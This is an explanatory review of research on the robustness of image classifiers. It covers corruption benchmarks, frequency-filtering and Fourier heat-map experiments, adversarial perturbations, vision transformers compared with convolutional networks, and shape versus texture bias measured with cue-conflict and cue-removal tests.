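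Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models with 49 kinds of alteration. The models often handled noise and compression well. Mild frosted-glass blur, which moves pixels around locally, lowered MMBench scores by about eight points on average, while a strong change in brightness lowered them by 1.6. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, came from enlarging the image and from elastic stretching, so a test of noise alone would have missed the models' worst weaknesses. Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 other alterations at their highest severity.

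Very strong noise can still prevent a model from making use of an image. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, connected an image encoder to GLM-5.3, a large language model that previously handled only text. Access to the images raised its accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 21.0 points, from 41.9% to 62.9%. Moderate noise caused no clear overall loss. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, as large as the entire range of pixel values, lowered accuracy by 21.4 points on a slightly smaller set of questions, to about the level expected with no image. The remaining accuracy of some 40% reflects what the model can work out from the text, but a reader who did not know the score without images could easily mistake it for partial robustness.

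*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports the result closest to ordinary classification, a test of identifying bird species with salt-and-pepper noise on 15% of the pixels. The share of birds labeled with the right species fell from 85.6% to 71.8% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 69.4% to 56.3% for InternVL3. On multiple-choice questions about the same set of birds, InternVL3 fell only from 61.2% to 59.5%. Both models have newer versions, so the scores are out of date, but they show that the measured effect of the same noise on the same pictures depends heavily on how the model is asked for its answer.

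These studies suggest that moderate noise is no longer the general problem for large multimodal models that it was for the networks of 2016 to 2018. However, noise still lowers accuracy by more than ten points on fine distinctions, such as those between bird species, where the label depends on small details.

### What a benchmark score can show

A benchmark applies the same alterations to the same pictures, so it can show which of two classifiers does better under those conditions. A single bad result can also disprove a claim of robustness, as the Stickers distortion did for ViT-H. Both uses require a sensible score before corruption. In *BRUCE* (2026), a test with corrupted science questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on a set of multiple-choice chemistry problems before any corruption. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the questions, but random guessing would normally score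 above zero, so a problem with the answer format or the scoring seems at least as likely. In either case, the score cannot fall, so the test cannot measure robustness on these problems.

Benchmark scores do not estimate how often a classifier will fail in use. The mCE, for example, weights all 15 corruptions equally, however common each one is in the world. Based on the published scores, ResNet-50's error rate is about 32% under changes in brightness and 71% under Gaussian noise. If nine in ten corrupted pictures at some site had altered brightness and the rest had noise, the classifier would mislabel about 36% of them, compared with about 67% if the proportions were reversed.

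The weights given to different corruptions can change which classifier ranks higher. A version of VGG-19 with a normalisation step between its layers has a lower mCE than ResNet-18 (81.6% against 84.7%), but it makes more errors on pixelated images (about 61% against 57%). ResNet-18 is therefore the better choice for cameras that produce low-resolution images, despite its worse overall score.

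## Experiments that filter or disturb chosen frequencies

Benchmark corruptions such as fog or compression alter many spatial frequencies at once, so the scores give little information about which frequencies a classifier depends on. A filter can remove one part of the spectrum and leave the rest unchanged. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used filters this way on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. The SVHN photographs show house numbers seen from the street.

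They made two altered copies of each collection. A low-pass filter kept only the components within a fixed distance of the lowest frequency, which for CIFAR-10 meant 377 of the 1,024 in each colour channel. A random filter deleted about a tenth of the components, the same ones in every picture. Jo and Bengio then trained 200-layer convolutional networks on each version of CIFAR-10 and tested every network on all three:

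| Training images | Accuracy on unfiltered images | On low-passed images | On randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 94.8% | 76.6% | 88.7% |
| Low-passed | 93.7% | 92.9% | 82.9% |
| Randomly filtered | 93.5% | 65.8% | 94.1% |
| All three | 94.6% | 92.8% | 93.7% |

The ordinary network lost 18 points of accuracy when the filter removed fine detail. The network trained on low-passed images labelled 92.9% of them correctly, so they still contained the information needed for the task. Adding layers hardly helped, since a 92-layer network lost 20 points. On house numbers the loss was only about six points, although that filter kept just 61 frequency components.

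Jo and Bengio conclude that convolutional networks tend to learn surface statistics of a dataset rather than the abstract concepts behind the labels. The results fit that conclusion but do not establish it. A filter with a sharp cut-off leaves faint ripples around edges, so some of the lost accuracy may come from these unfamiliar ripples rather than from missing detail. Jo and Bengio also judged by eye that the objects stayed recognisable, without testing people. Training on all three versions narrowed the gap to under two points, but they doubt that this taught the network anything deeper, since some other alteration might open a new gap.

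### What a network can learn from each band

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts at a chosen distance *r* from the lowest frequency. They present eight test images for which ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, labelled the original and the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part wrongly. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, while the high-frequency part is barely visible. Because these eight examples were chosen, they show that this can happen but don't measure how often.

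Wang and colleagues also trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of images, then tested them on unfiltered images. With *r* = 16, the network trained on low frequencies reached 77.1% accuracy, while the one trained on high frequencies reached 12.8%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Both networks correctly labeled more than 93% of their own training images. The researchers infer that what a network learns from low frequencies carries over to new images far better than what it learns from high frequencies.

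The comparison is uneven because the low-frequency network's training images lacked only some weak detail found in the unfiltered test images, while the high-frequency network's training images lacked the strongest components.

Yin and colleagues avoided this mismatch by filtering the training and test images in the same way. On ImageNet, where chance accuracy is 0.1%, networks reached over 30% accuracy on images so heavily low-passed that they looked like blobs of colour. They reached about 50% on severely high-passed images, although the patterns were nearly invisible until the experimenters rescaled the pixel values. Fine detail therefore contains a lot of information about the label that generalises to new photographs.

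Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, trained ResNet-18 on versions of STL10, another collection of small photographs. They removed either the high or the low frequencies from each image and filled the gap with the same band from a randomly chosen training image, so the network could learn only from the band that still belonged to the labelled picture. Networks limited to either band fitted their training images well. The high-frequency network did much worse on validation images, while the low-frequency one generalised better and was more robust to Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. This supports the asymmetry that Wang and colleagues reported, but the comparison is uneven because borrowed low frequencies are a much stronger distraction than borrowed high ones.

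These training experiments show that a network can use a frequency band when no other frequencies are available, but they do not show that an ordinary network does so when it has the whole spectrum. Testing that requires altering the input of a network trained on normal images, as Jo and Bengio did in the first row of their table.

Wang and colleagues tracked a network during normal training. After one pass through the data, it correctly labelled around 40% of the training images from their lowest frequencies alone (*r* = 4). When they shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise, it learned almost nothing from those frequencies, and training took 300 passes instead of 100. They suggest that a network learns coarse patterns first because these reduce its errors fastest, and learns fine detail later to gain the remaining accuracy.

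The pattern also appears in RetinaNet, a network that locates objects. Trained on normal photographs, it had a detection score of 35.6% on unfiltered images, 27.5% on images with only the low frequencies and 10.7% on images with only the high ones. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 test images, it detected some objects better without the high frequencies, for no reason apparent to a person.

### How to build a Fourier heat map

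Removing a band is a coarse test. Yin and colleagues instead disturbed images with one grating at a time and recorded the errors in a Fourier heat map. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a position (*i*, *j*) in the spectrum, which fixes the spacing and direction of the stripes.
2. Build the grating *U*<sub>*i,j*</sub>, an image whose transform is zero everywhere except at that position and its mirror image, and scale it to length 1.
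3. Multiply it by a fixed strength *v* and by a random sign *r*, either 1 or −1, and add it to a test image *X*, separately for each colour channel:

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

4. Repeat this for many test images and calculate the share that the classifier labels wrongly.
5. Colour the cell (*i*, *j*) according to this error rate, and move on to the next position.

The map has the lowest frequencies at its centre and the highest towards its corners. For a 32-by-32-pixel image it has 1,024 positions, but most come in mirrored pairs that share a grating, so there are 514 different gratings. For CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used gratings of strength 4 and 1,000 test images. For ImageNet, they used a strength of 15.7 and the full validation set, and mapped the central 63 by 63 positions.

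On both datasets, the normally trained network was highly sensitive to gratings at all but the lowest frequencies, so moderately wide stripes disrupted it as well as fine ones. Some of the ImageNet gratings cut accuracy to below 30%, and stronger ones, with a length of 24, cut it to below 10%, although a person could still recognise the objects.

A heat map measures how sensitive a network is to each frequency, which can differ from how much the network uses that frequency to classify photographs. A network may respond strongly to a grating at some frequency even if the photographs contain nothing useful there, because training did nothing to suppress the response.

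### Gains on noise, losses on fog and contrast

The heat maps were meant mainly to explain a puzzling earlier finding by Ford and colleagues. Two training methods, noise augmentation and adversarial training, had made networks more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, but less robust to fog and low contrast. Noise augmentation adds random noise to training images. Adversarial training repeatedly computes adversarial perturbations against the network and trains it to label the altered images correctly. It lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66% to 55.29%.

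Yin and colleagues propose that both methods push a network away from high frequencies and towards low ones. To test this, they needed a number for how high-frequency a corruption is. For a corruption *C*, they take the change it makes to an image, *C*(*X*) − *X*, pass the change through a high-pass filter *H*, and calculate the share of the energy that remains:

$$\text{high-frequency share}=\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

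"A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision" measures the share of each corruption's energy that passes through a high-pass filter, averaged over all images and severities. On CIFAR-10, the filter keeps a square of frequency components 27 wide out of 32. Gaussian noise has equal expected energy at every frequency, so its share before clipping is 27² / 32², or about 71%. Fog and loss of contrast have much lower shares because they mostly change broad patches. The measure is rough because the square leaves out fine stripes that run exactly horizontally or vertically.

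The tests used CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five severities for five of the networks. The low-pass network receives low-pass filtered images during training and testing. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that its designers tuned for accuracy on clean images.

| | Normal | Noise augmentation | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AutoAugment |
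|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 68.8% | 60.0% | 85.6% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 91.6% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
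| All 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

Noise augmentation gained 25 points on shot noise and lost 25 on contrast. Methods that favour low frequencies tended to gain more on corruptions with a larger high-frequency share. The low-pass filter is especially informative because it removes high frequencies by design, and it produced the same pattern of gains and losses as the two training methods.

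The heat maps also show that noise augmentation and adversarial training made the networks far less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. Yin and colleagues confirmed the increased sensitivity to low frequencies by adding random noise limited to a small square of the lowest frequencies. The normally trained network then made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

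Results on ImageNet were similar. Noise augmentation raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 69.6%, but lowered it from 57.2% to 47.4% under fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% under low contrast. A high-pass filter in front of the network had the opposite effect, raising accuracy to 64.6% under fog and 49.1% under low contrast but lowering it to 39.8% under Gaussian noise. The filter had this effect even though it changes the low end of the spectrum only slightly, removing just the components that are constant horizontally or vertically, including the average brightness.

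A few results fit less well. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, yet noise augmentation lowered accuracy on motion blur from 80.8% to 77.2%.

The result also depends on the choice of average. Adversarial training raised mean accuracy on corrupted images by almost four points, but it worsened the mean corruption error, which is measured relative to the normal network's errors, from 100% to 108%. On altered brightness, for example, the error rate rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, an increase of about eight points, but to two and a half times the baseline.

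AutoAugment did best overall, with a mean corruption error of 64%, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast transformations to keep the test fair. It improved robustness to noise without reducing robustness to fog, so the trade-off between the two depends on the training method. AutoAugment was still worse than normal training on pixelation, and its heat map shows that it was more fragile at some frequencies.

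They also trained networks on all the corruptions they could generate except one, then tested them on the missing one. Accuracy was higher than with normal training for 12 of 13 corruptions, and was 90.2% on contrast. The training set often contained a close relative of the missing corruption, such as speckle noise when shot noise was left out, which may explain why these results look more encouraging than the failure to transfer between types of noise that Geirhos and colleagues found.

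### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If frequency explained everything, training on low-frequency noise should protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues tested this prediction themselves. They measured how strongly the benchmark's fog changes each grating, generated random noise with the same typical strength at every frequency, and used it to augment the training images. Accuracy on fog fell at every severity:

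| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 96.06% | 94.84% | 93.95% | 90.72% | 74.29% |
| Training on fog-like noise | 90.90% | 87.26% | 81.20% | 71.75% | 46.26% |

The heat map showed that the training reduced sensitivity to low-frequency gratings, but this robustness did not extend to fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that the two ends of the spectrum differ because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore the high frequencies with little loss but cannot ignore the low ones.

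Another likely reason is that matching the spectrum doesn't match the phase or how the change depends on the underlying image. Fog covers a scene with a connected haze and weakens its contrast, whereas noise with random phases scatters light and dark blotches over it. The two changes present a classifier with different problems even though they have the same energy at every frequency.

Engineers can use a corruption's frequency spectrum to predict fairly well that training on Gaussian noise will help a classifier with other fine-grained disturbances and may harm its performance in fog, but they can't use it to determine what to train on to make the classifier work in fog.

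### Adversarial perturbations and fine detail

Fine detail is faint to people but useful to networks, and Wang and colleagues argue formally that relying on it can make a network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Suppose a network labels an image correctly but mislabels its low-frequency part. If an adversary may change the image by at least the distance between the two, substituting the low-frequency part is a successful attack, so the network is accurate on this image but not robust. The argument is valid, but it applies only to images that the network labels this way and only if the permitted change is that large.

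Wang and colleagues also noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer filters, in which neighbouring weights have similar values. A smooth filter responds little to high frequencies. They smoothed the filters of a normally trained network by adding to each weight a multiple of its eight neighbours. At the strongest setting, clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%, while accuracy under a standard attack rose from 0.3% to 8.6%. Adversarial training reached 40.3% under the same attack, with a clean accuracy of 70.7%. Smooth filters can therefore explain only a small part of the robustness gained from adversarial training.

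Yin and colleagues measured the spectra of adversarial perturbations. Perturbations computed against a normally trained network were spread evenly over all frequencies, like Gaussian noise. Those computed against an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, much like the photographs. Removing high frequencies, for example by JPEG compression, is a poor defence because an adversary can find errors at low frequencies instead.

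### Which frequencies people and networks depend on

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) gave people and networks the same test of frequency sensitivity in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. They turned ImageNet photographs grey, reduced the contrast to 20%, and added noise confined to one octave, a band whose highest frequency is twice its lowest. They used seven noise bands and four noise strengths. Fourteen people and 76 trained networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. For each band, the experimenters found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%, and they fitted a bell curve to the results. The curve's width indicates how wide a range of frequencies a person or network depends on.

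Noise harmed people's recognition mainly within a band one octave wide, roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image, where each pair of light and dark stripes spans four to eight pixels. The band was two to four times as wide for most networks, with extremes of 2.30 octaves for the transformer ViT-B and 5.98 for one adversarially trained ResNet-50. At 5.98 octaves, the highest frequency is about 63 times the lowest, which covers nearly the whole range tested. Networks therefore fail under noise at both higher and lower frequencies that people can ignore.

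Among these networks, those with more adversarial training had a wider frequency range. This seems to conflict with the finding that adversarial training makes networks rely more on low frequencies. Low contrast may partly explain the conflict, because adversarially trained networks handle it badly and every picture in this test had only a fifth of its normal contrast. The type of test may matter too, since Subramanian and colleagues note that masking a band with noise and filtering it out give different results even in people.

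Filtering has a difficulty of its own, in that the loss from removing one band depends on which others remain. Suppose a network scores 10% with no usable image, 40% with low frequencies only, 20% with high frequencies only and 90% with both. The high frequencies add 10 points on their own but 50 on top of the low ones. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly, averages over all such cases. With *M* bands and a score *v*(*S*) for the network when only the set of bands *S* remains, band *i* receives

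$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq \text{bands other than } i}\frac{1}{M}\binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

In the example, the high frequencies receive 30 points and the low frequencies 50, which add up to the full gain of 80. Luo and colleagues use this formula with a score based on the network's probability for the correct label.

*Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) divides the spectrum into 25 bands and uses Shapley values to score how much each band matters to two versions of ResNet-50. The adversarially trained version depended mainly on low frequencies, while the normally trained one was sensitive to higher ones. In one example, this sensitivity led the normal version to label an altered picture of a primate as an insect. The scores are evidence of which frequencies a trained network uses, which the single-band training experiments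 could not provide. However, the method relies on filtered images unlike any in the training set, so the scores may partly reflect errors caused by the images' unfamiliar appearance.

### Do transformers differ from convolutional networks?

Several comparisons suggest that plain vision transformers depend less on fine detail than convolutional networks do. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), ViT-B and ResNet-101 had similar clean accuracy (82.0% and 81.6%), but ViT-B was more accurate than the ResNets on low-passed images and less accurate on high-passed ones. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also found that low-pass filtering harms convolutional networks more than vision transformers.

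Which model performs better can depend on the strength of the filter. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports that a ResNet-50 with extra training data outperformed the transformer ViT-L/16 under mild low-pass filtering but did worse than it under strong filtering. High-pass filtering hurt the transformers most.

Tests with added disturbances support the same conclusion. According to *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022), ViT was most vulnerable to low-frequency noise and ResNet to high-frequency noise. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) limited adversarial perturbations to one part of the spectrum and found that plain transformers were more robust than convolutional networks to high-frequency perturbations. Adding convolutional parts to a transformer improved clean accuracy but reduced this advantage.

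One proposed cause is that attention computes weighted averages over the patches, which smooths out differences between them. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues mathematically that attention acts as a low-pass filter and that the other parts of a standard transformer can slow the loss of high frequencies but not reverse it. Measurements in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* also show that attention layers usually weaken the high-frequency part of the network's internal signals.

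However, these frequencies are measured across the grid of patches, not across the pixels. A transformer converts each patch, often 16 by 16 pixels, into a list of numbers before attention begins. That list already encodes detail finer than a patch, so smoothing between patches does not necessarily erase it. The mathematical result may therefore explain part of the difference, but not all of it.

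Training data, rather than architecture, may explain why some networks are more sensitive to high frequencies than others. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) compared Fourier heat maps for the transformer ViT-L/16, a standard ResNet-50 and BiT, a large convolutional network. ResNet-50 was fragile at high frequencies, but BiT was nearly as insensitive as the transformer across most of the spectrum, so convolution alone does not cause this fragility. Both BiT and the transformer were pretrained on a larger dataset than ImageNet.

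The transformer's design also matters. Swin, Twins and ConViT, which process images at several scales or build in some convolution-like behaviour, matched ViT-B on low-passed images and beat it on high-passed ones. The generalization that transformers rely on low frequencies reasonably describes plain ViTs trained in the usual way, but it is unreliable for models with different training data and designs.

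### Does changing frequency reliance change robustness?

If relying on fine detail makes networks fragile, networks trained without fine detail should respond more smoothly to small changes in their input. Luo (2025) examines this in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* using the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in a network's output to the change in its input. When the constant is large, a tiny change in the input can change the output greatly.

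The thesis derives an upper limit for this constant. For a function *f* with Fourier transform *f̂*,

$$K_f\le\int 2\pi\,\lVert\zeta\rVert\,\lvert\hat f(\zeta)\rvert\,d\zeta$$

where ζ is frequency. The factor ‖ζ‖ appears because a faster wave is steeper: sin(2πω*x*) has a maximum slope of 2πω, so doubling ω doubles the slope. But ζ here describes how quickly the network's output varies as one moves from image to image. It is not the spatial frequency of stripes within a picture, and a network could respond very abruptly to a change in broad, smooth patches. The formula alone does not prove that fine image detail causes fragility.

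Luo tested the link to image detail by training a small convolutional network on versions of CIFAR-10 with ten different low-pass cut-offs. The Lipschitz constant tended to be larger when the training images had more high-frequency content, both in an estimate from 500 validation images and in an upper limit calculated from the network's weights. This supports the idea that fine detail in the training data encourages abrupt responses, although the experiment used only one architecture and a fixed random seed. Because a Lipschitz constant describes the worst case, the results do not show how many errors ordinary noise would cause.

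Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the causal claim more directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with networks that had also been trained to produce internal signals resembling brain activity recorded from people looking at the same pictures. These networks resist adversarial perturbations better than normal ones, especially when the recordings come from later stages of visual processing.

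To measure which frequencies each network relied on, the researchers computed successful adversarial perturbations and calculated how their energy was divided among frequency bands. Because the perturbations are limited in size, they should concentrate their energy where the network is most sensitive. Across the networks, robustness rose with reliance on the human band of 28 to 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98) and on frequencies below 3.5 cycles (0.87). It fell with reliance on the highest band, 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81).

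Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to have these preferences. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases of frequencies outside a chosen band to destroy the image structure at those frequencies. They trained five copies of ResNet-18 for each condition on 50 ImageNet categories. The perturbation spectra confirmed that the networks had come to rely more on the chosen band, and the shift was larger than in the brain-guided networks.

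Steering networks towards the human band made them less robust to adversarial perturbations, and the stronger version of the training reduced their robustness further. Steering them towards low frequencies improved robustness modestly at best, and steering them towards both bands together made them less robust than normal networks. Scrambling only the human band also reduced robustness, but by less than scrambling only the lowest frequencies.

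The near-perfect correlation therefore did not identify a cause. Shao and colleagues suggest that the shift in frequencies is a by-product of learning more brain-like representations, and that robustness depends on what information a network extracts from a frequency band and how it organises it. They changed only the training images, so a network with frequency preferences built into its structure might behave differently.

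The result also concerns adversarial perturbations, not random noise, so it does not overturn Yin and colleagues' finding that a low-pass filter in front of a network raises accuracy under noise and blur. The filter helps because it removes much of the disturbance before the image reaches the network.

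## Experiments on reliance on texture and shape

Filtering an image cannot show whether a classifier recognises a cat by its outline or its fur, because both contain coarse and fine detail. The best-known test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNN stands for convolutional neural network). One of their pictures has the outline of a cat and the cracked grey skin of an elephant. The classifier's answer, "cat" or "elephant", shows whether it relied on shape or texture.

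### How to build a cue-conflict image

Style transfer combines the two source pictures. It relies on a trained network whose layers produce feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly some local pattern appears at each position. The feature maps of the cat photograph represent its layout. To represent the elephant skin without its layout, the method multiplies pairs of feature maps and adds up the products over all positions *p*:

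$$G_{ij}=\sum_{p}F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

Suppose one feature map responds to dark cracks and another to grey patches, and both have the values 1, 0, 1, 0 at four positions. Multiplying the two values at each position and adding the results gives 2. Shuffling the positions the same way in both maps leaves the sum unchanged, so it shows that cracks and grey patches occur together but not where. An algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its feature maps resemble the cat's and its sums resemble the elephant skin's.

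Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the standard set contains 1,280 images built from 160 shape pictures and 48 texture pictures. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, which uses the same set, describes five images for every pairing of 16 shape categories with 16 texture categories. The shape and texture categories are the same in 16 of the 256 pairings, so 1,200 images have conflicting categories.

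Each answer matches the shape, the texture or neither. With *n*<sub>s</sub> shape answers and *n*<sub>t</sub> texture answers,

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

If a network gives 300 shape answers, 500 texture answers and 400 that match neither, its shape bias is 300 / (300 + 500), or 37.5%, because the calculation excludes the other 400.

Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes how people labelled these images by shape almost every time, while four convolutional networks more often labelled them by texture. The shape bias was about 96% for people, 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16.

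### Local edges and whole outlines

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had already reached a similar result without style transfer in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, the networks classified a teapot with the surface of a golf ball by its texture rather than its shape. They did poorly on animal silhouettes and on glass ornaments that people name easily, and could not classify outline drawings at all.

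The most informative experiments altered silhouettes that the networks had labelled correctly. In one version, the experimenters scrambled the parts, destroying the overall form but keeping many local edges. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. In the other version, they kept the overall form but altered the contour locally. People had no difficulty recognizing these pictures, but the networks failed to classify them correctly.

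Baker and colleagues conclude that the networks can use edge segments and some relations between them, but do not represent the whole shape. The cue-conflict test cannot distinguish the two, because "cat" counts as a shape answer whether the network used the whole outline or just the ears.

### Training on Stylized ImageNet

In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues also tried to reduce the networks' reliance on texture through training. They redrew the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings and called the result Stylized ImageNet. Texture no longer predicts the label in these pictures, so a network can only do well by using shape. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of about 81% when trained on them, compared with 22% when trained on the original photographs.

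The effect on accuracy depended on whether ordinary photographs were also in the training set. The table gives clean accuracy and the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 76.1% | 76.7% |
| Stylized ImageNet only | 60.2% | 77.3% |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3% |
| Both, then fine-tuning on ImageNet | 76.7% | 73.8% |

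Training on stylized pictures alone lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and did not improve results on corrupted images. Training on both stylized pictures and ordinary photographs reduced corruption error by 7.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-tuning that model on ordinary photographs restored the clean accuracy but lost more than half of the improvement on corrupted images.

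### Does more shape bias bring more robustness?

The subtitle of the 2019 paper states that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The paper's results fit this claim only loosely, because the network trained only on stylized pictures was strongly biased towards shape but had a slightly higher corruption error than the network trained on ordinary pictures.

The older noise experiments fit the claim no better. In the 2017 comparison with people, AlexNet was less than half as accurate under noise as VGG-16, even though AlexNet has the highest shape bias of the four networks above and VGG-16 has the lowest. AlexNet is a weaker network in general, so this comparison is not a fair test of the claim, but it does show that shape bias cannot be the main factor in how well a network handles noise.

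A fair test has to separate two effects of stylization. It makes texture useless for predicting the label, which raises shape bias, and it exposes the network to a wide variety of surfaces, which could by itself teach the network to tolerate altered pixels. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these effects by training networks on different combinations of ordinary photographs, edge drawings and stylized pictures. Edge drawings emphasise outlines without adding variety of style.

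Training with edge information raised shape bias without a matching gain in corruption robustness. Models needed stylized training images to become highly robust, and the researchers found no clear correlation between shape bias and robustness across the variants. They conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that the increase in shape bias is a by-product. This is the most direct evidence on whether shape bias causes robustness, and it suggests that it does not.

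*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) compares the effects of architecture, training objective and data augmentation on shape bias. Architecture and objective had small effects, and augmentation had a much larger one. Networks trained with less aggressive random cropping and with added colour distortion, noise and blur classified a majority of the cue-conflict images by shape. They also did better than ordinary networks on out-of-distribution test sets, so augmentation is one reason why shape bias and robustness so often rise together.

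Standard training crops each photograph to a random rectangle and enlarges it. The rectangle may contain only a cat's flank, which shows the fur but not the animal's outline. Training on many such crops encourages a network to recognize cats by their fur.

Adding noise to training images hides fine surface detail, so a network that depends on this detail makes more errors and shifts towards using outlines, which raises its shape bias. The network also learns to handle noise, which raises its accuracy on noisy test images. Shape bias and accuracy on noisy images therefore both increase, even if neither causes the other.

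The same difficulty applies to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training regime modelled on how human sight matures. Because the regime changes the images and improves both reliance on shape and robustness, it cannot show that reliance on shape causes the robustness.

Hermann and colleagues found shape information in the internal activations of networks that classified images mostly by texture. When they trained convolutional networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, the networks learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. The architecture can therefore learn to use shape, at least the kind in these images, even though ordinary training produces a preference for texture.

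### Objections to the cue-conflict test

The debate so far assumes that cue-conflict tests measure what a network relies on. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. A network may follow texture in cue-conflict images because the texture is more conspicuous there, and still rely mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. The researchers raise three objections to how the 2019 experiment tested networks and people.

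Style transfer does not isolate texture, because the statistics it uses to describe a surface also carry over colours and small pieces of contour. A classifier's "texture" answer may therefore be a response to colour or local shape. One example image shows a boat drawn with the texture of chairs, which is hard to define except as parts of chairs.

The method also spreads the texture over the background. If an airplane fills a quarter of the image and clock faces fill all of it, three quarters of the clock texture lies outside the airplane. Convolutional networks add up local evidence across the whole image, which favours the cue that covers more of it.

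Their last objection is that human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, so someone unsure whether to answer "cat" or "elephant" could match the image to a cat's outline.

All three problems would widen the gap between people and networks. Burgert and colleagues ran a different experiment to find out how wide the gap would be without them.

### Removing one cue at a time

Instead of setting cues against each other, they weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy remains. Their main test used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, in five versions:

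- the original photograph;
- a version cut into a 3-by-3 grid of tiles and shuffled, which disrupts the global shape;
- a version cut into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled, which also disrupts local shape, since each tile is only about 37 pixels wide;
- a version smoothed with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour and so flattens surfaces but mostly spares edges;
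- a greyscale version.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of each photograph. The image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. Participants then chose from an alphabetical list of written category names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear".

The table shows accuracy on each altered version as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP ViT is a vision transformer trained to match pictures with their captions. The two ResNet-50 rows differ only in how the network was trained.

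| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
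| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |

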